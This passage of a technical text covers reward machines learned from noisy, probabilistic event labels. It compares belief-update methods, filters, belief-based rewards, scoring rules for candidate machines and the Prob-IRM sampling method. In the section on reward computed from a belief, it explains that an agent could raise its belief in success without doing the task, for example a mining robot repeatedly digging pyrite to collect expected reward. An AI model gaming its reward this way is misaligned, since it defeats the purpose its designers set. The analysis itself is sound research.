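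Suppose the agent digs in the cell with a 0.3 probability of gold. The update correctly gives a 0.3 probability that it has gold. If it digs there again, the update raises this to $0.3+0.7\times0.3=0.51$, and after $k$ digs to $1-0.7^k$, or 0.97 after ten. But the correct probability stays at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. The formula $1-0.7^k$ is correct for an agent that crosses $k$ different cells, each with its own independent 0.3 chance of a coffee machine.

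The Coffee task has the same problem. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the agent gets a coffee reading of 0.65 in one cell and stays there for two more steps, getting the same reading each time. Its belief in $u_1$ rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96.

Whether 0.96 is too high depends on how the sensor errs. If the sensor always makes the same mistake at that cell, repeated readings add no information and the probability should stay at 0.65. If each reading has an independent error, two detections in the same cell justify 0.995, so even the update's 0.88 is too low. The update's error is larger when the second reading detects nothing. With both error rates at 1%, a non-detection exactly cancels a detection, so the probability of coffee should return to its prior of 2/108, or about 0.02. But the belief in $u_1$ stays at 0.65, because no label takes the Coffee machine from $u_1$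 back to $u_0$.

Very small probabilities accumulate too. When the coffee sensor is silent, there is still a probability of about 0.0002 that the agent is at a coffee machine. Over the 500 steps that Parac and colleagues allow for an episode, the belief that the agent has coffee grows to roughly 9%. That is about right if the agent lands on a random cell at every step, but if it stays in one cell throughout, the probability that it has coffee should never exceed 0.0002.

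This build-up affects training because Parac and colleagues end an episode once the belief in the two terminal states reaches 0.5. A leak of 0.0014 per step reaches that level within 500 steps. When they made the coffee, office and decoration sensors all noisy, agents that learned their own machine earned more reward than agents given the correct handwritten one. They attribute this to belief drifting towards $u_A$ more slowly in the learned machine, so that fewer episodes end early. Reward would therefore have been a poor guide to which machine was correct.

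Errors can also be linked within a single step, for instance when bad lighting spoils several readings at once. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) measures the effect of ignoring such links. Its method outputs a set of possible states meant to contain 90% of the probability. When errors affected several features together, the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the size required by the true joint distribution, but it did not lose coverage. Reducing the readings to a single state failed badly under the same errors. Linked errors within a step therefore made the set less precise, whereas repeated readings make a belief over the machine's states overconfident.

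### Three ways to infer the machine state

Li and colleagues prove that acting with a reward machine and an unreliable detector is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent whose observations may not reveal the full state of its environment. The hidden state of this POMDP pairs the environment's state with the machine's. The detector isn't part of the POMDP because it computes its output from observations the agent already has. A better detector can make a good policy easier to learn, but it can't change which policy is best.

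They also ask whether seeing the true labels would help. In a fully observable environment, it doesn't change the best policy, because the observed states and actions already determine the labels. In a partially observable one, it can help a great deal. In the paper's example, there are two hidden states that look identical and never change, and two actions that each earn a reward of 1 in a different state. The agent can only guess which action to take unless it sees a label that holds in just one of the states.

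In their framework, one module infers the machine state and a separate policy chooses actions. They compare three kinds of inference:

- *Naive* inference rounds each soft label to a hard one and advances the machine as if that label were correct. One wrong label can put the machine in the wrong state for the rest of the episode.
- *Independent Belief Updating*, or IBU, is the recursive update above.
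- *Temporal Dependency Modelling*, or TDM, uses a model that outputs a belief over machine states directly from the history, for example a recurrent neural network.

The correct belief after a history $h_t$ of observations and actions is $\Pr(u_t\mid h_t)$. Li and colleagues call an inference method *consistent* if, given some ideal detector, it outputs exactly this belief for every possible history. All three methods are consistent under full observability. The ideal detector for Naive and IBU reports the true label with certainty, and the one for TDM reports the true machine state.

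Only TDM is consistent under partial observability. Naive inference fails whenever the correct belief is split. If an event holds in one of two equally likely hidden states that the agent can't tell apart, the correct belief is split evenly, but Naive inference always puts all the probability on one machine state.

The counterexample for IBU changes the observations so that each has a 0.5 chance of revealing the hidden state. If the first observation reveals nothing, the correct belief is 0.5 that the event has occurred and the machine has left its initial state. The second observation shows that the environment has always been in the state where the event never holds, so the machine must still be in its initial state. IBU can't move the 0.5 probability back, because the machine has no edge returning to the initial state. No detector can fix this, because the error comes from IBU's recursive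 update.

Consistency is a weak requirement, though. Under full observability, it requires only that a method work with a perfect detector, so a consistent method may still fail with an imperfect one. The mining robot always sees its position, so its environment is fully observable and IBU is consistent there, but with the robot's actual probabilities, IBU's belief still reaches 0.97 for a worthless cell. TDM is consistent almost by definition, since its ideal detector outputs the correct belief.

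### Experiments in four environments

Li and colleagues tested the three methods in the mining problem and three larger environments:

- In Traffic Light, the agent drives along a road to fetch a package and bring it home, and incurs a delayed penalty if it runs a red light. Its camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the intersection.
- In Kitchen, the agent must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each has a one-in-three chance of being done at the start, but the agent can't check until it enters the kitchen.
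- In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car reads the name of one of 18 colours, and must touch the pillar of that colour and then enter a portal.

In the larger environments, the detectors were neural networks. Li and colleagues trained them on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour in each environment (between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps), with true labels and true machine states. All three methods learned from the same episodes. In the mining problem, the detector was the fixed set of probabilities, and TDM was the same as IBU except that it updated the belief only the first time the robot dug in a cell.

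Averaged over 8 runs, TDM learned about as fast as an agent that had the true labels, and ended with similar reward, in all four environments. A policy with memory but no access to the reward machine made little progress in any of them. The results of Naive and IBU depended on the environment:

| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Often digs in the pyrite cell at 0.6, then goes to the depot | Digs in the same cells repeatedly | Digs in several different cells |
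| Traffic Light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Faces the light and waits for green | Behaves like IBU |
| Kitchen | Enters and does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

In Traffic Light, the chance that the unseen light is red is usually below 50%. Naive inference rounds it down to "not red" every time, so it records no violation when the agent reverses. IBU keeps the chance of a violation in its belief, and the agent learns to avoid that risk.

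The result is the opposite in Kitchen. An agent outside the door has a one-in-three probability for each chore being done. IBU applies this probability independently at every step, so its belief that a given chore has been done by step $t$ grows as $1-(2/3)^t$. After ten steps outside, it gives about a 95% probability that all three are done, when the correct figure is 1 in 27, or under 4%. The agent therefore has little reason to go in. Naive inference rounds each one-third down to "not done", which is also inaccurate but sends the agent into the kitchen, where it can see which chores are done. Keeping the probabilities does harm here, although it helped in the other environment and the chance of the hidden event was below a half in both.

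Li and colleagues measured accuracy separately from reward, on 100 test episodes of random behaviour. They used the log-likelihood of the true machine state, which is the logarithm of the probability a method gives that state, averaged over all steps. A probability of 1 scores 0, and a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. They set a floor at $\ln 0.01\approx-4.6$. Without it, a single mistake by Naive would score minus infinity. TDM was the most accurate method in all four environments.

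In Colour Matching, all three methods led to good policies even though only TDM was accurate on the random episodes. Li and colleagues think the trained agents avoided the doubtful cases. The detectors were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and an agent can reduce that uncertainty by driving closer to the pillar.

Li and colleagues' setup had advantages that most learners wouldn't have. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they kept training the detectors on data from the current policy, so the detectors couldn't become outdated when the agent's behaviour changed. The policies also learned from the true rewards, which they no longer needed after training.

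In a further test in 2024, Li and colleagues replaced the trained detector for Traffic Light with GPT-4o, a vision-language model with no training on the task. The model had to name the colour of the cell that contained a red triangle. With its answers, Naive and IBU tracked the machine state nearly as well as with the trained detector, and far better than with an untrained network.

Newer results suggest that this success depends heavily on the event. Parac and Ardon report that Gemma-4-31B, a model from 2026, was right on 99.6% of labels in a simple grid world. In images of a simulated robot, it was right 98% of the time about whether a drawer was unlocked, but only 59% of the time about whether a window was fully open. Its "open" labels were hardly informative, since the window was open in 43% of the frames it labeled that way, compared with 36% of all frames.

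TDM's advantage is of limited use to an agent that must also learn the machine. Its training data must include the true machine state at every step, which requires already having the machine and the true labels. The model is also specific to one machine, so each new candidate machine would need its own model. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that some transitions may be too rare in the data for the model to learn. The version of TDM in the mining problem needs no such training, but it works only because the robot can recognise a cell it has dug before. The method of Verginis and colleagues has the same limitation.

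### Readings that can lower a belief

IBU can't take back a transition because it weights every old state by the same label probabilities. Parac and Ardon's filter lets those probabilities depend on the state. If $\tilde L$ is the reported label, then

$$b_t(u)\;\propto\;\sum_{u'}b_{t-1}(u')\sum_{L}P(L\mid u')\,P(\tilde L\mid L)\,\mathbf 1[\delta^u(u',L)=u],$$

with the results rescaled to sum to 1. An old state in which the reading would be surprising now loses weight. Suppose the belief is 0.65 on "has coffee" and 0.35 on "no coffee yet", and a detector with both rates at 0.95 reports whether the agent is holding a cup. It reports no cup. That reading has probability 0.05 if the agent has coffee and 0.95 if it doesn't, so the belief in "has coffee" falls to $0.0325/(0.0325+0.3325)\approx0.09$.

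This requires something that stays visible after the event, such as a cup in the hand. It wouldn't help the mining robot, because the robot's machine state doesn't record which cells it has tried, and digging in the same cell would keep raising the belief. The filter also assumes that reading errors are independent from step to step. If a camera misses the cup in every frame, the belief will settle on the wrong state.

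Parac and Ardon tested the filter under the independent errors it assumes, flipping each true label at random with a fixed probability. They used two tasks on an 8-by-8 grid with six coloured shapes. In the ordering task, the agent must visit all six shapes, with red before blue and blue before green. In the avoidance task, it must visit a red, a blue and a green object in that order and never touch a triangle. The table gives the success rate over five runs.

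| Flip rate | Ordering: Naive | IBU | Filter | Avoidance: Naive | IBU | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

Parac and Ardon attribute IBU's collapse on the ordering task to a flat prior, under which every label is equally likely before the reading. Repeated readings have little to do with it. With a flat prior and a flip rate of 2%, the probability that an event occurred when the detector is silent is 0.02. In their data, the agent is on a red object in 5.5% of steps, and using that base rate as the prior would lower the probability to about 0.001. Over an episode of average length, 47 steps, the belief that the agent has visited a red object unnoticed reaches 61% with the flat prior, compared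 with about 5% with the measured base rate. The comparison therefore puts IBU at a disadvantage, since Parac and colleagues run the same update with measured base rates.

The filter tolerates some error in its assumed flip rate. On the ordering task, assuming half the true rate did no harm. Assuming double the true rate lowered success by 0.02 when the true rate was 2%, but reduced it to zero when the true rate was 5%, because the belief became too diffuse to learn from. When the true rate is uncertain, it seems safer to underestimate it somewhat.

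On the simulated robot, where the errors came from the vision-language model, IBU scored below Naive on three of four tasks, though two of those gaps were small compared with the spread between runs. When the task was to put a cube in a drawer and open a window, the success rates were 0.53 for Naive, 0.44 for IBU and 0.73 for the filter, about the same as the 0.72 with true labels. Part of the filter's gain may come from its machines, which had extra states, for example for an unlocked drawer, that the other two methods didn't use. On the closing and locking task, the filter reached 0.53, but a different learning algorithm trained on the same uncertain labels reached 0.92. A low success rate can therefore reflect the learning algorithm as much as the quality of the belief.

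### Reward computed from a belief

An agent with only a belief can't be sure which move its machine made, or therefore which reward is due. Parac and colleagues pay the expected reward, which weights the reward for each possible move by its probability. When success earns 1, failure −1 and everything else 0, this reduces to

$$r_t=\big[b_t(u_A)-b_{t-1}(u_A)\big]-\big[b_t(u_R)-b_{t-1}(u_R)\big].$$

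An agent that is certain the machine is in $u_0$ and receives the soft label used to compute the matrix above gets a reward of $0.006-0.100=-0.094$, mostly because it may have stepped on a decoration.

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure, so the agent has an incentive to raise its belief in success without doing the task. If the mining robot learned from such rewards, it could dig ten times in the pyrite cell, where the detector gives gold a probability of 0.3 each time, then walk to the depot and collect an expected reward of 0.97 for delivering pyrite. Li and colleagues avoid this by training on true rewards. Parac and colleagues train on belief-based rewards and report that overestimated beliefs had minimal practical effect in their experiments.

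If a belief can fall, the agent may have to lose reward it has already received. Parac and Ardon track the expected total reward so far and give the agent the change in that total at each step. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 for coffee. When the belief in "has coffee" reaches 0.65, the agent has received 0.65 in total. When the cup detector then lowers the belief to 0.09, the agent receives −0.56.

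*Reward shaping* adds small rewards for progress, so the agent doesn't have to reach the goal by luck before it learns anything. Parac and colleagues give each machine state $u$ a potential $\Phi(u)$, equal to the number of states minus the length of the shortest path from $u$ to $u_A$. They average the potential over the belief to get $\tilde\Phi(b)=\sum_u b(u)\,\Phi(u)$, and add $\gamma\,\tilde\Phi(b_t)-\tilde\Phi(b_{t-1})$ to the reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This form of shaping doesn't change the best policy.

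The potential depends on the edges of the machine, including those the agent hardly uses. The full Coffee machine has a direct edge from $u_0$ to $u_A$, so both $u_0$ and $u_1$ are one step from the goal and have a potential of 3. The agent therefore gets no bonus for picking up coffee. Without that edge, the potential of $u_0$ would be 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, a coffee detection at 0.65 would then earn $0.9\times2.65-2\approx0.39$, while a step on which nothing happened would earn −0.2. In tests on the Coffee task, shaping made agents learn faster and slightly raised their final reward.

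## Scoring a candidate machine against soft traces

With error-free labels, a candidate machine either fits an episode or doesn't. A soft trace allows many grounded traces, and a machine usually fits some and contradicts others. To compare machines, a learner needs a measure of fit between 0 and 1 and a rule for combining it over episodes. A rule that looks reasonable can score a wrong machine above the correct one, even when the detector is perfectly calibrated.

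### Expected consistency

Let $\tilde\lambda$ be the soft trace of an episode, $y$ its outcome (goal, failure or incomplete), and $M(\lambda)$ the outcome that machine $M$ gives for a grounded trace $\lambda$. The *expected consistency* of $M$ with the episode is

$$C(M;\tilde\lambda,y)=\sum_{\lambda}P(\lambda\mid\tilde\lambda)\,\mathbf 1[M(\lambda)=y].$$

The learner can compute the sum over all grounded traces without listing them, because the belief in a machine state after the last step equals the total probability of the grounded traces that end there. So $C$ is the final belief in $u_A$ if the episode reached the goal, the final belief in $u_R$ if it failed, and the remaining belief if it was incomplete. One pass through the trace gives all three values, in time proportional to the number of steps.

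Manginas and colleagues work through an example with three propositions and two steps, which allow 64 grounded traces. Their machine accepts a trace unless someone drives fast right after being tired or meeting a blocked road. Two updates, instead of a sum over all 64 traces, give an acceptance probability of 0.742. On their hardest task, with sequences of 30 steps, their program processes a batch of 16 in 0.08 seconds, while DeepStochLog, a more general probabilistic logic system that computes the same answer, takes about 30 seconds. The automata in *DeepDFA* (2026) also have a probabilistic semantics, but they read exactly one symbol per step, so a reward machine fits only if each of the $2^{|P|}$ labels counts as a separate symbol.

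In one example, the agent steps onto the coffee machine and later walks into the office. Its sensors have error rates of 1%, so the coffee detection has probability 0.65 and the office detection 0.48. If we ignore the tiny probabilities at other steps, the Coffee reward machine ends in $u_A$ with probability $0.65\times0.48\approx0.31$, which is its expected consistency if the episode reached the goal.

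This definition doesn't depend on when the machine reached $u_A$. A machine that accepts at the second step of a five-step episode gets full credit, although reaching $u_A$ would have ended the episode there. When fitting grounded traces, Parac and colleagues exclude such machines by requiring that the terminal state come only after the final label. The equivalent for a soft trace is to replace the final belief in $u_A$ with its increase at the last step, $b_n(u_A)-b_{n-1}(u_A)$.

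The recursion needs little computation because it assumes that labels are independent from step to step. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) need the same kind of probability for trajectories in which a transformer generates each piece from all the earlier ones. They call the exact computation infeasible and approximate it. If each label depends only on the one before it, the recursion still works, provided that the learner tracks a joint belief over the last label and the machine state. *Transducing Markov sequences* (2014), a database paper, studies this intermediate case and analyses how hard it is to compute the probability of an answer when the query is a finite-state machine with output.

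### Checking only the most probable grounded trace

A test that takes less computation is to check the candidate against only the most probable grounded trace. If the propositions are independent, that trace takes the more likely value of each proposition at each step, which amounts to thresholding at 0.5. In the coffee example, the trace contains coffee but not office, because office has a probability of only 0.48. The trace has probability 0.34, and the Coffee machine doesn't accept it, so the test rejects the correct machine on a successful episode.

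The same problem arises in process mining, which analyses the event logs of organisations. *Conformance Checking Over Stochastically Known Logs* (2022) compares a known process model with a trace whose events carry probabilities. In an example from *Ranking the Top-K Realizations of Stochastically Known Event Logs* (Lepsien, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024), a program reads a doctor's notes and finds light pain (0.7) or severe pain (0.3), then ibuprofen (0.6) or opiates (0.4). The most probable reading is ibuprofen for light pain (0.42), which raises no concern. Someone who looked only at that reading would miss the higher combined probability (0.46) of wrong treatment, either opiates for light pain (0.28) or ibuprofen for severe pain (0.18).

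Summing over the few thousand most probable traces helps only when the data are short. Lepsien and colleagues simulated logs of 50 events, 15 of them uncertain with three alternatives each. The 10,000 most probable traces, out of some 14 million possible ones, covered about 53% of the probability, and coverage fell exponentially as the logs grew. This approximation is unnecessary for a machine with a handful of states, because the belief update gives the exact sum.

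### Linear and logarithmic scores

$C_i(M)$ is the expected consistency of $M$ with episode $i$ of $N$ episodes. The *linear score* is the average, $\frac1N\sum_i C_i(M)$, and higher is better. It equals the expected share of episodes that $M$ would fit if the learner drew one grounded trace at random from each. The *logarithmic score*, or cross-entropy, is $-\frac1N\sum_i\ln C_i(M)$, and lower is better. Manginas and colleagues use cross-entropy to train a detector when the machine is known. Parac and colleagues use it to decide when to look for a new machine, but their search minimises a weighted count of unexplained grounded traces, which is closer to the linear score.

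A small worked case, not a published result, shows how far apart the two can be. Every episode contains one detection with a calibrated probability of 0.65, and the agent reaches the goal exactly when the event really occurred. So 65% of episodes succeed and the other 35% end incomplete. Compare the true machine, which accepts if the event occurred, with a machine that always accepts:

| | True machine | Machine that always accepts |
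|---|---|---|
| Expected consistency, successful episodes | 0.65 | 1 |
| Expected consistency, incomplete episodes | 0.35 | 0 |
| Linear score (higher is better) | 0.545 | 0.65 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.647 | infinite |

The machine that ignores the event ranks above the true machine under the linear score. The logarithmic score rules it out with an infinite loss, because it gave probability 0 to something that happened. Even if the learner keeps every probability at or above 0.01, the machine that always accepts has a loss of about 1.61, two and a half times that of the true machine.

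If success has probability $q$ and a machine forecasts it with probability $p$, the expected linear score is $qp+(1-q)(1-p)$. This is a straight line in $p$, so whenever $q$ exceeds a half, the best forecast is 1. The learner has kept the probabilities, but its score favors machines whose forecasts are rounded to 0 or 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe the same defect in weather forecasting and elsewhere. A score is *proper* if a forecaster can't expect to do better by reporting something other than the true probabilities. The linear score is not proper, and it encourages forecasters to exaggerate whatever they think most likely.

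How much damage this does depends on the rest of the data. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the episodes are clear negatives, in which the detector rules the event out and the agent doesn't reach the goal. The true machine scores 1 on these and the machine that always accepts scores 0. The true machine is ahead when

$$r+0.545(1-r)>0.65(1-r),$$

which holds once $r$ exceeds $0.105/1.105$, or about 9.5%. For a general detection probability $q$ above a half, 0.105 becomes $(2q-1)(1-q)$. This is largest at $q=0.75$, where the true machine needs 11% clear negatives. If $q$ is below a half, the linear score prefers a machine that never accepts, and only clear positives can correct it.

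The ten percent condition is usually easy to meet during random exploration, but it may be harder to meet once the agent has learned the task. Suppose the Coffee task has a reliable office sensor and a coffee probability of 0.65, and a simpler, wrong machine drops the coffee step and accepts any visit to the office. The clear negatives are office visits with no coffee detection, and a trained agent makes very few of them. Parac and colleagues warn that traces collected by an agent exploiting its machine concentrate on near-optimal paths. A learner using the linear score might therefore include the coffee step early in training and drop it later. Updating the base rate makes this less likely, because the trained agent's coffee probability is 0.96, and at that value 3.5% clear negatives are enough.

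The result also changes if successful and incomplete episodes get equal total weight. Both machines in the table then score exactly 0.5, and any clear negatives put the true machine ahead. Parac and colleagues use similar weights, so the example in the table doesn't apply directly to their method.

### Why cross-entropy favours the true machine

The general argument needs two assumptions. First, given the soft trace, the true labels must follow the product distribution $P(\lambda\mid\tilde\lambda)$. This is stronger than having each proposition calibrated on its own. Second, the observed outcome must be the one that the true machine $M^*$ gives for the true labels. Among episodes with the same soft trace, the fraction with outcome $y$ is then exactly $C(M^*;\tilde\lambda,y)$. For any other machine $M$, the expected loss exceeds that of $M^*$ by

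$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_y C(M^*;\tilde\lambda,y)\,\ln\frac{C(M^*;\tilde\lambda,y)}{C(M;\tilde\lambda,y)}\right].$$

The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two machines' forecasts. It is never negative and is zero only if the forecasts are identical, so no machine can have a lower expected cross-entropy than the true one.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the general theorem behind this. A score is proper exactly when the true conditional distribution minimises its expected value (in their convention, lower is better). They don't discuss reward machines, but the theorem applies directly, with the soft trace as the input and the episode's outcome as the forecast target. The theorem also covers the Brier score, which has the practical advantage of staying finite. In the example above, the Brier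 score is about 0.23 for the true machine and 0.35 for the one that always accepts.

The true machine gets the best expected score under any proper scoring rule, but Waghmare and Ziegel note that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with infinite data. The choice of rule therefore matters when the true machine has more states than the learner's search allows, because every candidate is then wrong.

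The argument also fails if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose the detector in the example outputs 0.95, although only 65% of its detections are genuine. The true machine's loss rises from 0.65 to 1.08. Now add an irrelevant event that has a correct probability of 0.7 in every episode, and consider a machine that requires both events. Its forecast probability of success is $0.95\times0.7\approx0.67$, close to the actual rate of 65%, so its loss is only 0.65. Cross-entropy therefore selects a machine with a spurious requirement, because the extra factor of 0.7 offsets the detector's overconfidence. With the calibrated value of 0.65, the machine with the extra requirement has a loss of 0.72, and the true machine's loss returns to 0.65. The linear score ranks these two machines correctly even with the overconfident detector (0.64 for the true machine against 0.55), but it still gives the highest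 score to the machine that always accepts.

Dependence between steps can cause a similar error even when the detector is calibrated. Suppose the mining robot digs three times in a cell that has a 0.3 probability of holding gold, and either every dig yields gold or none does. If the digs are treated as independent, the true machine, which requires one piece of gold, predicts success with probability $1-0.7^3\approx0.66$. A machine that requires two pieces predicts 0.22, which is closer to the correct 0.3, so its loss is lower (0.63 against 0.88). Successful episodes with a single dig would reveal the error, but a robot that always digs several times never produces them.

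### What the outcome reveals about the events

So far the probabilities of the grounded traces have come from the detector alone. The outcome is evidence about them too. Under the Coffee machine, an agent can't reach the goal without coffee, so a successful episode implies that it reached a coffee machine, however weak the detection was. In general, Bayes' rule reweights the grounded traces as follows:

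$$P(\lambda\mid\tilde\lambda,y,M)=\frac{P(\lambda\mid\tilde\lambda)\,\mathbf 1[M(\lambda)=y]}{C(M;\tilde\lambda,y)}.$$

Traces that contradict the outcome get weight 0, and the others keep their relative weights. In the episode with coffee at 0.65 and office at 0.48, success raises both probabilities to nearly 1. If the agent instead crossed three cells with a coffee probability of 0.3 each and then succeeded, the probability for each cell rises only to $0.3/0.657\approx0.46$, because success implies that the agent found coffee in at least one of the cells but doesn't identify which.

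These weights depend on the machine, so they can make even a wrong machine appear to fit almost any trace. If the coffee sensor had stayed silent throughout the successful episode, the weights under the Coffee machine would still imply that the sensor had missed a coffee machine. The poor fit would show up in the denominator, which would be about 0.0005 and add more than 7 to the log loss. A learner that scores a machine only by its fit to its own reweighted traces will miss this, because that fit is always perfect.

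The learner doesn't have to list the grounded traces here either. Let $\beta_t(u)$ be the probability that the labels after step $t$ take the machine from state $u$ to a state that matches the outcome. It is 1 or 0 at the last step, and a backward pass fills in the rest:

$$\beta_{t-1}(u)=\sum_L P_t(L)\,\beta_t(\delta^u(u,L)).$$

The probability of label $L$ at step $t$, given the outcome, is $P_t(L)\sum_u b_{t-1}(u)\,\beta_t(\delta^u(u,L))$ divided by $C$. This is the forward–backward algorithm for hidden Markov models, and it takes about twice as much computation as the belief update alone.

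*Expectation-maximisation* uses the reweighting to learn a machine. It alternates between weighting the grounded traces under the current machine and finding the machine that best explains the weighted traces. When this is applied literally to deterministic machines, the machine barely changes between iterations, because every trace that keeps any weight already fits the current machine, and a new machine must fit all of those traces too.

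The usual remedy is to suppose that the observed outcome differs from the machine's with some small probability $\varepsilon$. The learner then multiplies the weight of each trace that doesn't fit by a small number instead of 0. The best new machine is the one that maximises the total weight of the traces it fits, which is the linear score on reweighted traces. So a solver that can only add up penalties for unexplained examples can still reduce cross-entropy, as long as the learner recomputes the weights between searches.

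The result depends on the starting machine, though. In the earlier example with detections at 0.65 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, if the learner starts from the true machine, reweighting puts almost all the weight on traces that agree with the outcomes. The true machine then fits about 99% of the weight, and the machine that always accepts fits 65%. If the learner starts from the machine that always accepts, the weights don't change, because that machine gives the same outcome for every trace. It still fits 65% of the weight, against 54.5% for the true machine, so the learner stays with the wrong machine. To avoid this, the learner would have to try several starting machines and compare their log losses at the end.

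### A penalty for size

Even a proper score needs a preference for small machines. In a finite set of episodes, some extra state will usually fit the sensor's accidents slightly better than the true machine does. *Minimum description length* gives a principled penalty by choosing the machine that minimises

$$\ell(M)-\sum_i\log_2 C_i(M),$$

where $\ell(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write the machine down. The second term is the number of bits needed to record the outcomes, given the machine and the soft traces. A Bayesian learner that gives each machine a prior probability proportional to $2^{-\ell(M)}$ makes the same choice.

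Suppose a code names the start and end state of each edge and marks each proposition as required, forbidden or ignored. With three propositions, it uses about 44 bits for the Coffee machine's five edges and about 16 bits for the two edges of a machine that ignores coffee and needs only the office. The coffee step therefore has to save about 28 bits elsewhere.

Suppose the agent walks into the office with an office probability of 0.95 and a coffee probability of 0.02, and nothing happens. Recording this outcome takes 4.3 bits under the machine without coffee and almost none under the Coffee machine, so seven such episodes save enough bits to offset the extra edges. If the coffee probability is 0.65 instead, an episode saves only 0.74 bits on average, and the learner needs about 38 episodes. Doubtful detections are therefore weak evidence that still adds up over many episodes. Under the linear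 score, they would on average count against the Coffee machine, so collecting more of them wouldn't help.

The data term should be a sum over episodes. If the learner divides it by the number of episodes but leaves the size penalty unchanged, the penalty carries the same relative weight however many episodes the agent collects. A rule about decorations that matters in 1% of episodes might then never improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it.

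### Machines with equal scores

Some ties are harmless because the tied machines behave identically. They may differ only in the names of their states, or one may split a state into two equivalent copies. The size penalty removes the redundant copies. Among deterministic machines that agree on every possible input, the smallest is unique apart from the names of its states, a standard result in automata theory restated in *Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata via Q-Learning* (2025). Parac and colleagues also remove much of the duplication from renaming by requiring the solver to use the lowest-numbered states first, which speeds up the search.

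Machines that are not equivalent can also tie. Two machines get the same score on every episode, under either linear or logarithmic scoring, if they agree on all grounded traces with non-zero probability. The size penalty then selects the smaller machine, which may be the wrong one, as in the building where every route to the office passes the coffee machine.

Soft labels can leave two reward machines tied even when error-free labels would separate them. Suppose a camera can't distinguish coffee from tea and gives each a probability of 0.5 whenever it sees either. The reward machines for "coffee, then office" and "tea, then office" differ on many grounded traces, but they give identical forecasts on every soft trace from this camera. A proper score can identify the correct forecasts but can't choose between machines that share them, so more episodes won't separate these two without a better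 detector.

Conversely, the score can separate machines that no true trace distinguishes. The two versions of the Coffee machine that differ only on cells with both coffee and a decoration fit the true labels equally well on a map without such cells. But if a camera gives certain objects a probability of 0.5 of being coffee and 0.5 of being a decoration, the product formula assigns 0.25 to the impossible combination of both. If half of these objects are decorations and end the episode in failure, the log loss is 0.69 for the version in which decorations always cause failure and 0.84 for the version in which coffee takes precedence. The score would consistently favor the first version, but only because the formula assumes the two events are independent.

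## Sampling possible traces and learning with weighted examples

A score can rank candidate machines, but a learner still has to search for good ones, and solvers like the one Xu and colleagues use need definite labels. Prob-IRM (Probabilistic Induction of Reward Machines) gets these labels by sampling several grounded traces from each soft trace. It then passes the samples to a solver that can leave some of them unexplained. Parać and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 with tables of action values. In October 2026, Parać and colleagues extended it with neural-network policies, which also work in continuous environments.

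### A solver that can leave examples unexplained

The solver is ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples. Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, describe its version for noisy data. Each example carries a *penalty*, which a set of rules $H$ pays if it fails to explain the example. ILASP returns the rules that minimise

$$\text{length}(H)+\sum_{e\text{ unexplained by }H}\text{penalty}(e).$$

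If every penalty is infinite, the rules must explain every example. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues used ILASP this way in ISA, the method on which Prob-IRM builds. Finite penalties let the solver leave an example unexplained when explaining it would take too many rules. If the penalties are too small, it leaves too many examples unexplained. In a toy case from Parac and colleagues, one rule of length 2 explains two examples. With a penalty of 1 on each example, ILASP instead returns no rules, because the empty set already explains one example and incurs a penalty of only 1 for the other, which is less than the rule's length.

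A reward machine has one rule for each edge and one for each condition on that edge. In a test of how size trades off against fit, Parac and colleagues set the length of an edge rule to 2 and of a condition rule to 1. The edge for picking up coffee has three conditions (coffee, no office, no decoration), so its total length is 5. The full Coffee machine has a length of 20, and a machine that ignores coffee has a length of 7.

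ISA adds states one at a time until some machine fits all the examples. Prob-IRM can't do this because, with finite penalties, even a machine that is far too small counts as a solution, so the search would stop there. Prob-IRM instead allows up to ten states from the start, with at most one edge from any state to another, and the solver uses as many states as it needs.

### Why one weight per trace is not enough

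Penalties allow a simpler design than sampling, in which the learner keeps only the most probable trace and gives it a weight that reflects the detector's confidence. *FFNSL* (Cunnington, Law and colleagues, 2021) does this for images. It keeps the most probable class for each image and sets the example's weight from the lowest confidence among them. For instance, four playing cards recognised with confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.80 and 0.94 give a weight of 81, where full confidence would give 101.

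Parać and colleagues rejected a single weight per trace for reward machines because one number can't show which label is doubtful or what else might have happened. In the earlier successful episode with coffee at 0.65 and office at 0.48, the solver would receive only the most probable trace, "coffee alone reaches the goal", with a weight of 53. The low weight reduces the penalty for ignoring this false example, but the solver would still not receive the true trace, in which the agent visits both.

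The lowest confidence also overstates how likely a long trace is to be correct. Ten independent readings at 0.9 are all correct only 35% of the time, yet the lowest confidence is still 0.9. Multiplying the confidences would give the right probability for that one trace. But a trace with fifty such readings would then have a weight of about 0.5%, and no other trace would receive the remaining 99.5%.

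### From a soft trace to weighted examples

Prob-IRM turns each finished episode into examples as follows:

1. It draws ten grounded traces. For each proposition at each step, it makes the proposition true with the probability in the soft label.
2. It compresses each trace by deleting empty labels and then merging identical neighbours, so {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office} becomes {coffee}, {office}.
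3. It gives every trace the known outcome of the episode. It also adds the beginnings of successful and failed traces as incomplete examples, here {coffee}.
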